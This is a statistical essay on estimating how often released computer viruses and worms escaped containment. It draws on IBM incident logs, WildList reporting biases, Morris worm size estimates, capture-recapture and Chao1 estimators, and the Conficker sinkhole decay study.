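The number of viruses seen in incidents is a minimum for the number released, because somebody must have released each of them. By the end of 1991 this minimum was a little over 100. Suppose, for illustration, that five of the viruses known at that time proved uncontained. The rate would be nearly 5 percent if we divided by the minimum, and about 0.7 percent if we divided by all the viruses collected by then. The true rate could be lower still if many released viruses were never collected.

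The size of a collection also depends on what the collectors count as a separate virus. Kephart and White generally counted two viruses as different if their code differed by at least several bytes, but they counted a virus that encrypts itself differently in each copy as one virus. Under this rule, someone who changed a few instructions in Stoned created a new virus, even if the change did not affect how well it spread. Kephart and White called the number of different viruses "somewhat fuzzy" and treated their collection as an approximate lower bound on how many existed.

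Excluding every virus made with a kit would remove from the denominator viruses that hobbyists generated and that only ever existed in collections, but it would also remove at least one real release. F-Secure reports that in October 1993 someone in Helsinki found a PC almost completely infected with Math-Test, a virus made with the PS-MPC kit. The virus had come from a commercial-looking CD-ROM called "Software Vault, Collection 2".

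### Releases that died unnoticed

White compares virus writers to an inept arsonist who throws lit matches from a car window. Most matches go out, and the rare one that starts a forest fire is no better made than the rest. A virus on its first machine is just as vulnerable, since a bug may stop it from copying itself or the owner may reinstall everything because the PC is misbehaving. Once a virus is on thousands of machines, losing one of them makes no difference. Kephart, White and Chess (1993), in *Computers and epidemiology*, likewise found that many viruses "fail to thrive".

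The first section gave the probability that such an outbreak dies out as 1/R. It follows from the birth and death rates in the IBM model. Suppose that an infected machine passes the virus on at rate b and that people clean it at rate d, so that R = b/d. The next event on the first machine is a new infection with probability b/(b + d) or a cleaning with probability d/(b + d). Let q be the probability that the whole outbreak eventually dies out. A cleaning ends it immediately. A new infection leaves two infected machines, and the outbreak then dies out only if the chains of infection from both machines do. While infected machines are rare, the two chains hardly affect each other, so this has probability q². Therefore

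q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]·q²

Multiplying both sides by b + d and rearranging gives

(q − 1)(bq − d) = 0

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b, which is 1/R. If R is 1 or less, the outbreak is certain to die out. If R is above 1, q is the smaller solution, 1/R, because the probability that the outbreak has already ended starts at zero and rises only to the first solution it reaches. The virus therefore has a 1 − 1/R chance of establishing itself.

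If R is 1.25, the chance that a release dies out is 1/R, or 0.8. Of every 100 releases, 80 die out and 20 take hold, so there are five releases for each established outbreak. If R is 5, only 20 of every 100 die out, so there are 1.25 releases for each established outbreak.

| R | Releases that die out | Releases that take hold | Releases per established outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 99% | 1% | 101 |
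| 1.25 | 80% | 20% | 5 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 5 | 20% | 80% | 1.25 |

Outbreaks that die out are also small, because each infected machine in them infects 1/R others on average. At R = 1.25, the expected total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5 machines. At R = 5, it is 1.25 machines. Virus collectors and studies that watch a small part of the world's PCs will miss nearly all outbreaks of this size.

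The correction is modest if R was usually around 5 and very large if R was only just above 1. White and colleagues used a ratio of 5 in their simulation, but only as an illustration. They also report that even the most common viruses affected only a small percentage of PCs. In Solomon's model, the infected share levels off at 1 − 1/R, which is also the chance that a release takes hold. If a virus levelled off at 1 percent of PCs, the model would imply an R of about 1.01 and about 100 releases for every established outbreak.

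That is probably too high. Solomon assumes that any PC is equally likely to infect any other, but *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* attributes the slow spread of real viruses to people exchanging software locally. A virus can start with an R well above 1 and still spread slowly, because it soon runs out of clean machines nearby. The same paper explains the low infection rates in well-protected companies with a model in which people check neighbouring machines whenever they find an infected one. Neither explanation gives R for a typical virus, so an analyst has to report the result for a range of values.

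The calculation also assumes that each release starts on one machine. If an author plants k copies on machines that have no contact with each other, the release fails only if all k outbreaks fail, which has probability (1/R)^k. With R at 1.25, planting ten copies instead of one lowers the chance of failure from 80 percent to 11 percent. Math-Test presumably had this advantage, since it came on a CD-ROM that many people could have bought. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005) applied the same kind of model to network worms, using a branching process, in which each infected machine independently produces new infections, to find the condition under which worms like Code Red and Slammer die out.

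Because silent failures are so hard to count, it helps to split the base rate into two factors:

P(uncontained) = P(takes hold) × P(not stopped, given that it takes hold)

An analyst can use recorded outbreaks to estimate the chance that an established outbreak proves uncontained, and a range of values of R to estimate the chance that a release becomes established. If 10 percent of established outbreaks proved uncontained, the rate per release would be 2 percent if R was 1.25 and 8 percent if R was 5. For a new replicator that is already spreading on many machines, the analyst needs only the rate for established outbreaks and can ignore releases that died out unrecorded.

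Replicators with R below 1 never take hold, so an analyst cannot use the number of established outbreaks to estimate how many were released. There could have been fifty or fifty thousand. The analyst can either exclude them and state that the rate applies only to replicators able to sustain themselves, or include them and accept that the rate per release has no firm lower limit.

### Why later sample counts do not continue the series

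Antivirus companies have published far larger numbers since the 1990s, but these count distinct files, most of which don't replicate. AV-TEST's *Malware*, a statistics page from a German testing institute, reports more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports that the Russian company detected half a million malicious files a day in 2025. White and colleagues at IBM counted distinct viruses, and found three or four new ones a day in 1995, so the modern figures don't show that releases have grown more than a hundred thousandfold.

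The difference was already large by 2007. *The dark side of whitelisting* (Bontchev, 2007) describes a family of Trojan horses called Storm. A Trojan is malware that poses as something harmless and does not copy itself. Storm's server generated a new variant for each download, and about 54,000 variants came out in one week, none of which was the release of a replicator. Bontchev put the workload of antivirus companies at a little over 5,000 malicious programs a month, so if each variant counted as a program, that week would equal more than ten months of work.

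Replicators inflate file counts too. In *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples*, Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti (2018) examined all 1,261,882 new files that one security company received from its outside sources on November 18, 2015. More than 200,000 of them were firmware, the software built into hardware, and had arrived because the scanning site VirusTotal had recently started a service for analysing it. The researchers concentrated on 172,612 ordinary Windows programs. Using a tool that compares the names different antivirus products give to a file, they sorted 118,605 of these programs into 1,057 families.

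Allaple, a worm that was already about ten years old, accounted for 54,097 of the files. It makes many altered copies of itself on each machine it infects. Another 16,328 files came from Virut, a virus of similar age that turns each program it infects into a new malicious file. Together, the two families made up about 41 percent of the Windows programs that day. An analyst who counted each file as a release would record about 70,000 releases, although both families were years old and there may have been no new release of either that day.

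Restricting the count to viruses and worms still doesn't give the number of separate programs released. In one breakdown, AV-TEST's *Heightened threat scenario*, a report on 2018, puts viruses at 21.06 percent of malware and worms at 6.62 percent. These are shares of a file count, in which a single file infector like Virut can appear thousands of times.

Counting families is better, but family labels are an unreliable guide to the number of releases. In *Large scale malware collection*, Canto, Dacier and colleagues compared how two antivirus companies grouped the same 848 files. One company's label for a Virut variant covered files that the other divided among five names, including names for Allaple. Both companies could be right about some of these files, since Virut can infect a copy of Allaple. A family can also include several releases by different people, or new versions that the original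 author released years apart. Also, most families in a modern collection aren't self-spreading programs. Many of the largest in the 2015 data were unwanted programs such as advertising software, which people install by accident.

Some of the files can't run. Canto and colleagues collected 4,119 samples with honeypots, decoy systems that let attackers in so that researchers can capture their malware. Of these samples, 1,045 were corrupted, mainly because the download had stopped early. Most antivirus products still identified the corrupted files as malicious. Canto and colleagues conclude that building a representative collection of malware is "probably an impossible task".

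Modern figures on rarity should not be read as a continuation of IBM's falling share. Patel's *What's The Deal With Prevalence* (2016) reports that F-Secure's customers rarely encountered 99.7 percent of the threats in a random sample from early 2013. The remaining 0.3 percent isn't comparable with IBM's under 5 percent, because Patel counts how often customers encountered each individual file. Malware authors generate new files on demand to avoid recognition by scanners, so the same malware can be very common even if every copy is rare.

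Short lifetimes are misleading for the same reason. eWeek's *Attack Variants Living Shorter Shelf-Lives* (2009) reports that the Spanish company PandaLabs was tracking about 37,000 new threats a day and found that 52 percent of them circulated for less than 24 hours. Attackers were replacing each variant with a new one, so when a variant disappeared, it was rarely because defenders had succeeded. PandaLabs had recorded 18 million samples in its first twenty years and added 12 million in the first seven months of 2009.

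For the years after the 1990s, it is better to start from named worms and viruses with documented outbreaks, check whether each name covers more than one release, and then apply the correction for silent failures. The resulting denominator will be in the hundreds or thousands rather than the hundreds of millions, but nobody has established the exact figure.

### Runs that stayed within bounds

Runs of programs that their operators mean to confine are even harder to count than releases, because nobody has a reason to report a run that goes as planned, and any log eventually disappears. Shoch and Hupp's uneventful runs at Xerox are an exception, because the two researchers published a paper about their worms.

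Antivirus laboratories must have made a great many such runs. White says that many of the unseen viruses spread well in IBM's tests, so the laboratory was running live viruses on machines it meant to keep isolated. He doesn't give the number of tests, since his article is about why viruses succeed. If a virus had escaped, that incident would probably be better known than all the tests in which none did.

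Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues ran all 172,612 Windows programs in the 2015 data in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which analysts can watch what a program does. About 70,000 were Allaple or Virut files, so this one study included tens of thousands of runs of known replicators. These runs can't be added directly to a denominator, because most involved altered copies of the same worm and so tested the same barrier against the same behaviour repeatedly. The sandbox also had full internet connectivity, and the study was designed to measure the work of analysing malware, not to check whether copies got out.

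Missing runs can change the answer far more than missing releases. Suppose that an analyst finds ten published runs, two of which led to breaches, so the breach rate appears to be 20 percent. If laboratories made 10,000 comparable runs and had no other breaches, the rate is 0.02 percent, a thousand times lower. No formula like 1/R can estimate the number of uneventful runs, because that number depends on how often people chose to run the programs. It can only be obtained from a log kept at the time.

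## Finding the cases that did not become famous

Breaches can also go unrecorded. Bontchev's *The WildList—Still Useful?* describes one in a single paragraph. Someone at a large American company downloaded W97M/Ded.A, a Russian macro virus, to test antivirus products and accidentally released it. None of the company's own products recognised the virus, which infected 3,500 workstations. Bontchev knew about the incident because the company was a customer of FRISK, the Icelandic antivirus firm where he worked. An analyst who searched only for well-known escapes would miss it.

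The numerator can be too low for the same reason, and an error there changes the base rate more than an equal error in the denominator. In the invented example of 400 releases, finding five forgotten uncontained cases doubled the rate to 2.5 percent. Overlooking five releases that died out would hardly change it, since 10 in 395 is still about 2.5 percent.

### How a case enters the record

Somebody has to have a reason to write a case down, and each of the usual reasons favours some cases over others.

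| Reason for recording a case | Cases it favours | Cases it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Expensive worms, including some that stopped within hours, such as WannaCry | Replicators that spread for years and do little harm |
| Novelty | Viruses in their first months | Old viruses that are still spreading |
| Press attention | Viruses with a dramatic effect or a fixed date | Common viruses with neither |
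| Trouble for antivirus products | Viruses that products fail to detect or remove | Viruses that products remove without difficulty |

A list of billion-dollar worms can therefore include releases that count as contained under the coding rule and omit nearly all the releases that count as uncontained.

The last row of the table matters most for old viruses. In twelve years of antivirus research, Bontchev found that users tended to report a virus only when their product had a problem with it. Reports of the supposedly extinct Cascade virus resumed when Alan Solomon shipped a product that could not remove it. Network Associates, a large American vendor, saw the same effect with macro viruses. Its reports of whole families fell sharply after it updated its scanner to recognise them, because customers no longer had to send in each new variant. Competitors whose scanners still requested a sample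 of every new variant kept receiving reports of those families. An analyst with only Network Associates' figures might have concluded that the viruses were dying out.

Novelty has a similar effect. Bontchev observed that almost all the viruses added to the WildList, a regular list of viruses that specialists had seen in real incidents, were new. Hardly any returned after dropping off. If the specialists had reported every virus they encountered, some old ones should have reappeared from time to time.

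People also forget incidents. Dataquest's 1991 survey asked companies about virus incidents as far back as the start of 1990. Kephart and White converted the results into incidents per 1,000 PCs and compared them with IBM's log, which did not rely on memory. For the third quarter of 1991 the two nearly agreed, at 0.82 and 0.90. For 1990, Dataquest's figure was about a third of IBM's. Kephart and White suggest two possible explanations, fading memory and lower awareness of viruses in 1990.

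### Two viruses that sent their own reports

Researchers can rarely measure how many cases a list misses, because that requires a second count that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to report. Two virus writers accidentally provided such counts in 1998.

W97M/Groov.A, a Word macro virus, collected the network settings of the infected computer each time it copied itself and uploaded them to FRISK's server. FRISK received several hundred thousand uploads. An infected machine sent five to seven on average before its owner discovered the virus, so Bontchev put the number of infected machines in the tens of thousands. That estimate is probably too low, because the upload worked only on Windows 98. The WildList required a sample of the virus with each report, and over the same period FRISK received two reports of Groov that included one.

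Groov got onto the list anyway. *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* (Marx and Dessmann, 2007) includes a table that shows it as the most widely reported new entry of July 1998, with three reporters. A director of the WildList Organization told Bontchev that the missing reports therefore did not matter, because any virus that was really spreading would reach the list sooner or later. Bontchev replied that a virus causing only thousands of incidents might produce no usable report.

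A rough calculation supports him. If Groov infected 30,000 machines, FRISK received one usable report for every 15,000 infections. At that rate, a virus on 3,000 machines would produce 0.2 reports on average, and if reports arrive independently, the chance that FRISK receives none is e^(−0.2), or 82 percent. Even if ten firms were each as likely as FRISK to receive a report, there would be about a 43 percent chance that fewer than two of them did, which would keep the virus off the main list.

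The other virus, W97M/ColdApe.A, sent a taunting e-mail to Nick FitzGerald, then editor of *Virus Bulletin*, whenever it copied itself. By mid-December 1998, after almost 15 weeks, FitzGerald knew of hundreds of infected sites and had discussed the virus with many of the victims. According to the WildList Organization, no other reporter had mentioned it. Many of the victims were customers of Network Associates or Symantec, both of which had people reporting to the list. Bontchev suspected that some vendors avoided reporting viruses that their current product could not detect, because product tests were based on the list.

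If he was right, users reported the viruses that gave their products trouble, which left out old ones, and some vendors then withheld those same viruses, which left out new ones too.

ColdApe also shows how much prevalence figures depend on who receives the reports. In a 1998 Virus Bulletin prevalence table, ColdApe accounts for 1.76 percent of reports and Groov for 0.63 percent, although Groov had infected tens of thousands of machines. The magazine compiled the table partly from reports it received directly, and every working copy of ColdApe sent messages to the magazine's editor.

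### Duplicates, stale entries and missing reporters

The WildList also contained duplicate reports of some viruses. FRISK had partner companies and distributors around the world, some of whom reported to the list themselves. A customer might send a new virus to a distributor, who passed it to FRISK for analysis, and each firm could then report it. A single incident could therefore satisfy the rule that two reporters must have seen a virus. The list gave each reporter's company and product, but these didn't always reveal the connection. FRISK's product was called F-PROT and its partner Data Fellows sold F-SECURE, so the two looked unrelated. Users who ran several antivirus products and reported a virus to each vendor caused more duplicates.

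To identify old entries for removal, the organisation asked reporters which viruses they had *not* seen in the past eight months, but hardly anyone could remember. By Bontchev's account, a virus stayed on the list "essentially forever" until a director, Shane Coursen, went through a year of reports by hand, not long before Bontchev wrote. The dozens of DOS viruses on the main list in both 1995 and 1997 are therefore weaker evidence of persistence than they seem. Bontchev could find no working sample of three or four listed boot viruses, even in researchers' collections.

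The number of active reporters varied widely, and the number of new entries varied with it. Marx and Dessmann tabulated both for nearly every edition of the list from October 1995 to May 2007. In May 1998 no reporter was active and the list gained no viruses. That December, 19 reporters were active and the list gained 16 viruses. The official number of reporters grew from 33 to 84 over the period, but only 9 were active at the start and 11 at the end.

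The list gained an average of 13 entries a month, while by 2007 Marx and Dessmann's laboratory was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month. Most of that gap arose because the list accepted only replicators and the files were mostly Trojans, not because reports were missing. Marx and Dessmann accept that the list partly reflected a real decline in viruses and worms. They also note that it omitted Mac and Linux malware, and worms that existed only in a computer's memory, such as Slammer. An analyst who relied on it would therefore miss some of the best-known worms as well as obscure ones.

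### How fame distorts size

Press attention affects the recorded size of an outbreak as well as its chance of being remembered. The usual figure for the Morris worm is 6,000 infected machines, or a tenth of the Internet in 1988. Toohey (2025) still presents this figure as fact in *The Morris worm infected 10% of the Internet in 1988*.

Eichin and Rochlis (1989), who belonged to the MIT group that took the worm apart, describe the origin of the 6,000 figure in *With Microscope and Tweezers*. On the evening of November 3, two of MIT's computing managers told a Boston television crew that the Internet had 60,000 host computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. The 60,000 figure came from a talk at an engineering meeting the month before, and the 10 percent "was a pure guess". Some reporters explained that they had applied MIT's percentage to the whole Internet,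 but others wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines. Graham (2005), in *The Submarine*, also describes a guessed 10 percent being applied to 60,000 computers.

Later sources repeated the number with varying caution. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, says that nobody had made an official estimate and that other sites did not necessarily have the same proportion of vulnerable machines as MIT. It cites a Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the Internet and put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. The report's summary nevertheless says that the worm had "reportedly infected up to 6,000 computers", and GAO's web page for the report leaves out "reportedly". Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, written fifteen years after the worm, gives a range of 3,000 to 6,000, based on "some estimates".

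The lower range also has a problem. Eichin and Rochlis quote a message from Stanford saying that the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. Taken literally, that means more than 1,250 machines at one university, which would rule out the bottom of the Harvard range. But the worm could run on only two makes of computer, and the message's writer may have been guessing too. A fair entry for the worm's size would be "1,000 to 6,000, no count exists".

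This uncertainty affects the coding rule, which counts a release as contained once new infections fall below 1 percent of their peak monthly rate. Nearly all of the Morris worm's infections happened within days, so its peak monthly rate is roughly its total. With a total of 6,000, the cut-off would be 60 new infections a month, and with 2,000 it would be 20. A similar worm that kept infecting 40 machines a month would count as contained under the higher estimate but not under the lower one. Overestimating an outbreak's peak therefore makes the release more likely to count as contained.

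Estimates of cost vary even more. Virus Bulletin's *Morris Sentenced* reports that John McAfee of the Computer Virus Industry Association put the damage at $96 million, a figure that Cornell's inquiry called "grossly exaggerated and self-serving". The magazine preferred Spafford's estimate of $200,000, which is 1/480 of McAfee's. Spafford's estimate looks too low, because two government laboratories, NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore, told GAO that they had lost $72,500 and $100,000 respectively, mostly in staff time. If the total were $200,000, all the other sites on the Internet would have lost only $27,500 combined.

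The press exaggerated the threat from the Michelangelo virus before it had done any damage. Researchers first found the virus in New Zealand in early 1991. It overwrote part of an infected PC's hard disk if someone started the machine on March 6 of any year. As March 6, 1992 approached, press forecasts of the number of ruined PCs rose to hundreds of thousands and then to millions. White and colleagues, who had IBM's incident data, knew that Michelangelo was not among the most common viruses and expected it to destroy data on about as many PCs as would lose their disks to ordinary hardware failure that day. Afterwards, verified cases of destroyed data were hard to find in most places.

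IBM's figures were enough to cast doubt on the forecasts in advance. IBM measured about one incident per 1,000 PCs per quarter. If the world had 100 million PCs, that rate would have meant 100,000 incidents a quarter from all viruses combined. Kephart and White expected three to four infected PCs per incident in poorly protected organisations. Even at four, only 400,000 PCs would have been infected in a quarter, and Michelangelo caused only a small part of the incidents. Rates in homes and universities may have been higher, but they would have had to be far higher than IBM's for this one virus to reach a million machines.

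The burst of checking before March 6 also distorted the incident record, because reports fell below their earlier level in the following months. An analyst who treated reports as a measure of infections would conclude that an epidemic had been contained. There had been no epidemic, although the checking did remove some infections early.

A misread statistic can exaggerate the virus problem as much as a scare can. Dataquest had measured the share of *organisations* that had encountered a virus, whether they had 100 PCs or 100,000, but *The New York Times* reported that 63 percent of 600,000 PC *users* had encountered one. Kephart and White calculated that such articles made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was.

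### Comparing two lists

If two people search separately for cases, the overlap between their lists lets us estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

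For replicators, let n₁ be the number of cases on the first list, n₂ the number on the second and m the number on both. The share of the second list that also appears on the first, m/n₂, estimates the share of all N cases that the first list found, n₁/N. Setting the two equal gives

N = n₁·n₂/m

IBM's log for 1991 can illustrate the arithmetic. It has 35 viruses from North America and 69 from elsewhere, with 21 in both groups, so the estimated total is 35 × 69/21 = 115. The log contains 83 different viruses, so it would have missed 32. This is only an illustration, because the two halves of the log covered different places, and a virus that stayed in one region could not appear in both. This makes the estimate too high.

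The formula assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. This is usually false for lists of malware, because a conspicuous virus attracts everybody's attention. Suppose there are 200 viruses, 100 conspicuous and 100 obscure, and each of two reporters finds 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. Each list then has 100 viruses. The lists share 81 conspicuous viruses and one obscure one, so N = 100 × 100/82, or about 122. Together the reporters have found 118 viruses and missed 82, but the formula puts the number missed at about four.

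Positive dependence of this kind always lowers the estimate. Firms that share samples, as FRISK and its partners did, increase this dependence, so an analyst should treat them as one list. A better pair would be a list based on users' complaints and a count based on traffic from infected machines, such as one from FRISK's uploads or a sinkhole.

Inconsistent names have the opposite effect and raise the estimate, because missed matches lower m. *Virus Bulletin*'s table has separate rows for AntiExe and AntiEXE and for Cap and CAP, and divides Monkey among three names. If the analyst had missed three of the 21 matches in IBM's log, the estimate would have risen from 115 to 134.

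The number of uncontained releases is probably small, which makes the method very unstable. Suppose that one search finds six uncontained releases, another finds five, and three are on both lists. The estimate is 6 × 5/3 = 10, two more than the eight found. With only two in common the estimate would be 15, and with four it would be 7.5. Because one disputed match can change the estimate this much, it is safer to apply the method to all circulating replicators and use the result to judge how complete the search was.

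### Estimating from the rarest cases

A single list also carries information about what it lacks, provided that it records how often each case turned up. If many viruses turned up once and few turned up twice, there are probably many more that could have turned up and didn't. The Chao1 estimator, which takes its name from the statistician Anne Chao, turns this into a lower bound. Let f₁ be the number of viruses seen exactly once, f₂ the number seen exactly twice and f₀ the unknown number never seen. Then

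f₀ ≥ f₁²/(2·f₂)

To see why, suppose that a given virus turns up in the log λ times on average, at random, and that λ differs from virus to virus. The chance that it never appears is e^(−λ), the chance that it appears once is λ·e^(−λ), and the chance that it appears twice is λ²·e^(−λ)/2. Adding these chances over all viruses gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products,

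(Σ λ·e^(−λ))² ≤ (Σ e^(−λ)) × (Σ λ²·e^(−λ))

This gives f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂, and dividing by 2f₂ gives the bound f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2f₂). The two sides are equal only if every virus has the same λ. If some viruses are much harder to find than others, the true number missed is higher than the bound, so Chao1 gives a minimum.

In IBM's log for 1991, about half of the 73 viruses outside the top ten appeared only once, so f₁ is about 36. Kephart and White do not give f₂, the number that appeared exactly twice. If f₂ was 12, the bound is 36²/(2 × 12) = 54, so at least 54 circulating viruses were missing from a log that contained 83.

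| Assumed f₂ | Minimum number missed | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 108 | 191 |
| 12 | 54 | 137 |
| 24 | 27 | 110 |
| 37 | 18 | 101 |

The last row is the extreme case because only 37 of the less common viruses were seen more than once, so f₂ cannot have been larger than 37 unless some of the top ten appeared just twice. Whatever the true value of f₂, the log probably missed at least 18 viruses that its companies could have encountered. The log for the year to mid-1995 gives a similar result. White and colleagues report about 100 viruses outside the top ten, most of them seen in a single incident. If "most" means at least 51, f₂ was at most 49 and the lower bound on missed viruses is at least 27.

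These figures cover only viruses that had some chance of reaching the monitored companies. A virus that circulated only among home users in one country would have a λ of zero, and no calculation from this log could reveal it. Misidentification also raises f₁, because a common virus logged once under a wrong name looks like a rare one.

The bound also does not show how many of the missing viruses were uncontained. They could have died out quickly or spread at a low level for years. Rarity alone does not distinguish these cases, because the coding rule compares a replicator with its own peak and sets no minimum size.

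### A search protocol

The corrections work best on a search designed with them in mind. One workable procedure is as follows.

1. Fix the inclusion rule before looking at any cases. It should state the years, the platforms, what counts as a separate release and what counts as uncontained. An analyst who starts with the famous worms will be tempted to write a rule that fits them.

2. Choose at least three sources that learn about cases in different ways, such as a list of user reports, a log from a monitored group of machines, and traffic from infected machines. Note which sources share samples or staff, and merge those that do.

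3. Search by date and platform. A search by name returns only the replicators that somebody already remembers.

4. Give every release its own row, including those that crashed at once, infected a single office or died out without anyone's effort. Record every name it went by, the dates of its first and last confirmed new infections, and how the source arrived at its size. For the Morris worm, that last entry would say that the 6,000 came from a guess about MIT.

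5. Keep each source's findings separate until the search is over, and count how many sources found each release. Once the lists are merged, nobody can recover m, f₁ or f₂.

6. Draw a random sample from the full table and investigate every release in it as thoroughly as the famous ones. If 5 of 50 sampled releases turn out to be uncontained, the share among recorded releases is about 10 percent, however few of the five anyone had heard of. If the famous cases alone suggest 1 percent, the search for obscure ones is not finished.

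## Establishing whether a release was ever stopped

Every release in the sample needs a date on which it stopped infecting new machines. For most old replicators, the only evidence that they stopped is that people no longer reported them. In the 1990s Alan Solomon, who sold an antivirus product, tested how reliable that evidence was.

### The Cascade experiment

Hardly anyone was still receiving reports of Cascade.1701.A, a DOS virus, and some people thought it was extinct. Solomon then released a version of his antivirus product with the routine for removing Cascade deliberately disabled. Bontchev writes that Solomon's company began to receive many reports of the virus, because customers who couldn't remove it called technical support. Until then, all the popular products had removed it without difficulty, so users had no reason to report it.

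Few companies would repeat this test, because it left paying customers with a virus that their software could have removed. Bontchev preferred Roger Thompson's proposal that scanners automatically report every virus they find. But he warned that users might object to the loss of privacy, that infected files were often confidential documents, and that virus writers could scan their own collections to make viruses that had never spread look common.

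A period without reports is good evidence against a large surviving outbreak but almost none against a small one, because a small outbreak would probably have produced no reports anyway. At the reporting rate of the Word virus Groov, an outbreak on 3,000 machines has an 82 percent chance of producing no reports, and that chance falls to 5 percent only when the outbreak reaches about 45,000 machines. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a virus is gone or is alive on 3,000 machines. After a period without reports, the chance that it is alive drops from 50 percent to 0.82/(1 + 0.82), or 45 percent.

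Better evidence comes from activity that running copies produce without help from the infected computers' owners, such as calls to a command server, which a sinkhole can count.

### The Conficker sinkhole

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) is the longest careful study of this kind. It uses almost six years of records to measure how fast people cleaned up Conficker, which researchers first detected in November 2008.

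Conficker exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. A second version, released on December 29, 2008, also spread on USB devices and through shared folders with weak passwords. Every day, infected machines tried to reach 250 new domain names generated by the worm. Defenders had to register or block all 250, because the operators could send new instructions by registering any one of them.

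Researchers worked out the algorithm that generated the domain names, so they could predict them. The Conficker Working Group, a coalition of software companies, domain registries and academics, then registered or blocked the names in advance. The group twice made small errors in March 2009, and the operators used them to update part of the botnet to a version that generated 50,000 names a day. In April the operators used the updated machines to sell fake antivirus software, which almost a million people bought. They largely abandoned the botnet after that.

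The defenders pointed the domains they held at their own servers, which logged the IP address and time of each connection. The logs run from February 2009 to September 2014. Most patches and other countermeasures dated from early 2009, so the later trend in the logs mainly reflects how quickly infected machines disappeared.

### Addresses and machines

The logs contain 223 million distinct addresses for 2009 alone, many times the number of infected machines. Internet providers often give a customer a new address, so the same machine can appear in the logs under several addresses. In Germany an address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months. An infected PC that was on every day for a week would look like seven infections in Germany and one in the Netherlands.

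Other errors make the count too low. All the machines in an office may share one public address, so forty infected PCs can look like one. A firewall can block the calls, and a machine that is switched off or offline makes none. Dark Reading's *Russia, U.S., and Ukraine are home to highest numbers of Conficker-infected IP* reports that Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks botnets, published its Conficker figures with a warning that one address may not represent one infection.

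Asghari and colleagues counted the distinct addresses in each hour and averaged the results. Few machines change address within an hour, so this removes most of the over-counting. The hourly count leaves out machines that were off at the time, but this doesn't affect the rate of decline if the count always includes the same fraction of the infected machines. In that case, a 37 percent fall in the count means the number of infected machines fell by 37 percent too.

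Some apparent clean-ups were measurement errors. When the sinkhole servers went down, the measured number of infections dropped sharply and then recovered. Asghari and colleagues discarded the 10% of weekly values furthest from the surrounding two-month median, because infected machines are very unlikely to vanish and return all at once. They excluded India, where providers put many customers behind shared addresses, and Malaysia, where the drops lasted for months and probably came from filtering. In China the count fell sharply near the end of 2010, perhaps because machines had moved to a newer type of address that the sinkhole couldn't observe.

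Different methods can give very different infection counts for the same worm. eWEEK reports that Kaspersky found 200,652 addresses in one day on Conficker's peer-to-peer network, while it estimated total infections in the millions. Only machines with the newer version of the worm used that network to exchange updates.

A sinkhole also counts running copies, whether or not they are still infecting anything. A network telescope, which records traffic sent to unused addresses, comes closer to measuring spread, because a worm that scans for victims at random will hit some of those addresses. But in October 2008, before anyone had detected Conficker, CAIDA, an internet research centre in San Diego, was recording 1,000 to 2,000 addresses an hour probing the worm's entry point. A worm with few active copies left could go unnoticed in such background traffic, and a telescope can't detect spread by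 USB stick.

### Six years of clean-up

The infections followed a similar course in all 62 countries that Asghari and colleagues analysed. They grew quickly, levelled off and then shrank by a roughly constant percentage each week. After the peak, the fitted curve is

bots(t) = H·e^(−γ(t − t_P))

where H is the height of the peak, t_P is its date and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, which gives a fall of 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37 percent a year. Countries with slow clean-up managed about 23 percent and the fastest more than 50 percent. At the median rate the botnet takes about a year and a half to halve and almost ten years to shrink to 1 percent of its peak. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the worm appeared.

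Several countries had set up national centres to speed up the cleanup. The centres collected data on infected machines, passed it to internet providers so they could notify customers, and offered help with removal. Asghari and colleagues compared countries with and without such programmes and found no visible difference in growth, peak or decline. Germany, Japan and Australia were among those with programmes. A statistical test on the rates of decline gave a p-value of 0.54, so a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance more than half the time if the programmes had no effect.

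That result doesn't prove the centres useless, because only a handful of countries had one and the test could easily miss a modest effect. Staff at the German centre also said much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. But participants in Germany and the Netherlands confirmed that providers had received the Conficker data. The providers may have judged a botnet without an operator too harmless to spend money on. Two North American providers that notified customers said some customers ignored repeated notices and others soon caught the worm again.

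DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* gives a slightly later count than the study, with more than 700,000 addresses still routinely contacting the sinkholes nearly seven years after Conficker first appeared. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* cites the security firm Trend Micro's figure of over 2.5 million infections in 2017, but a total for a whole year isn't comparable with a sinkhole count.

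If the 700,000 had kept falling by 37 percent a year, roughly 4,000 would be left at the end of 2026. The true number could well be higher, since the machines easiest to clean tend to be cleaned first. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), by a co-author of Jan Hoff at the security company Dragos, reports that companies monitoring the networks of factories and other industrial sites for the first time in years often discover 10 to 70 different worms. The infected computers are too old to run modern security software, and the operators can't take them out of service because the plant depends on them. Some are offline, so no sinkhole could count them.

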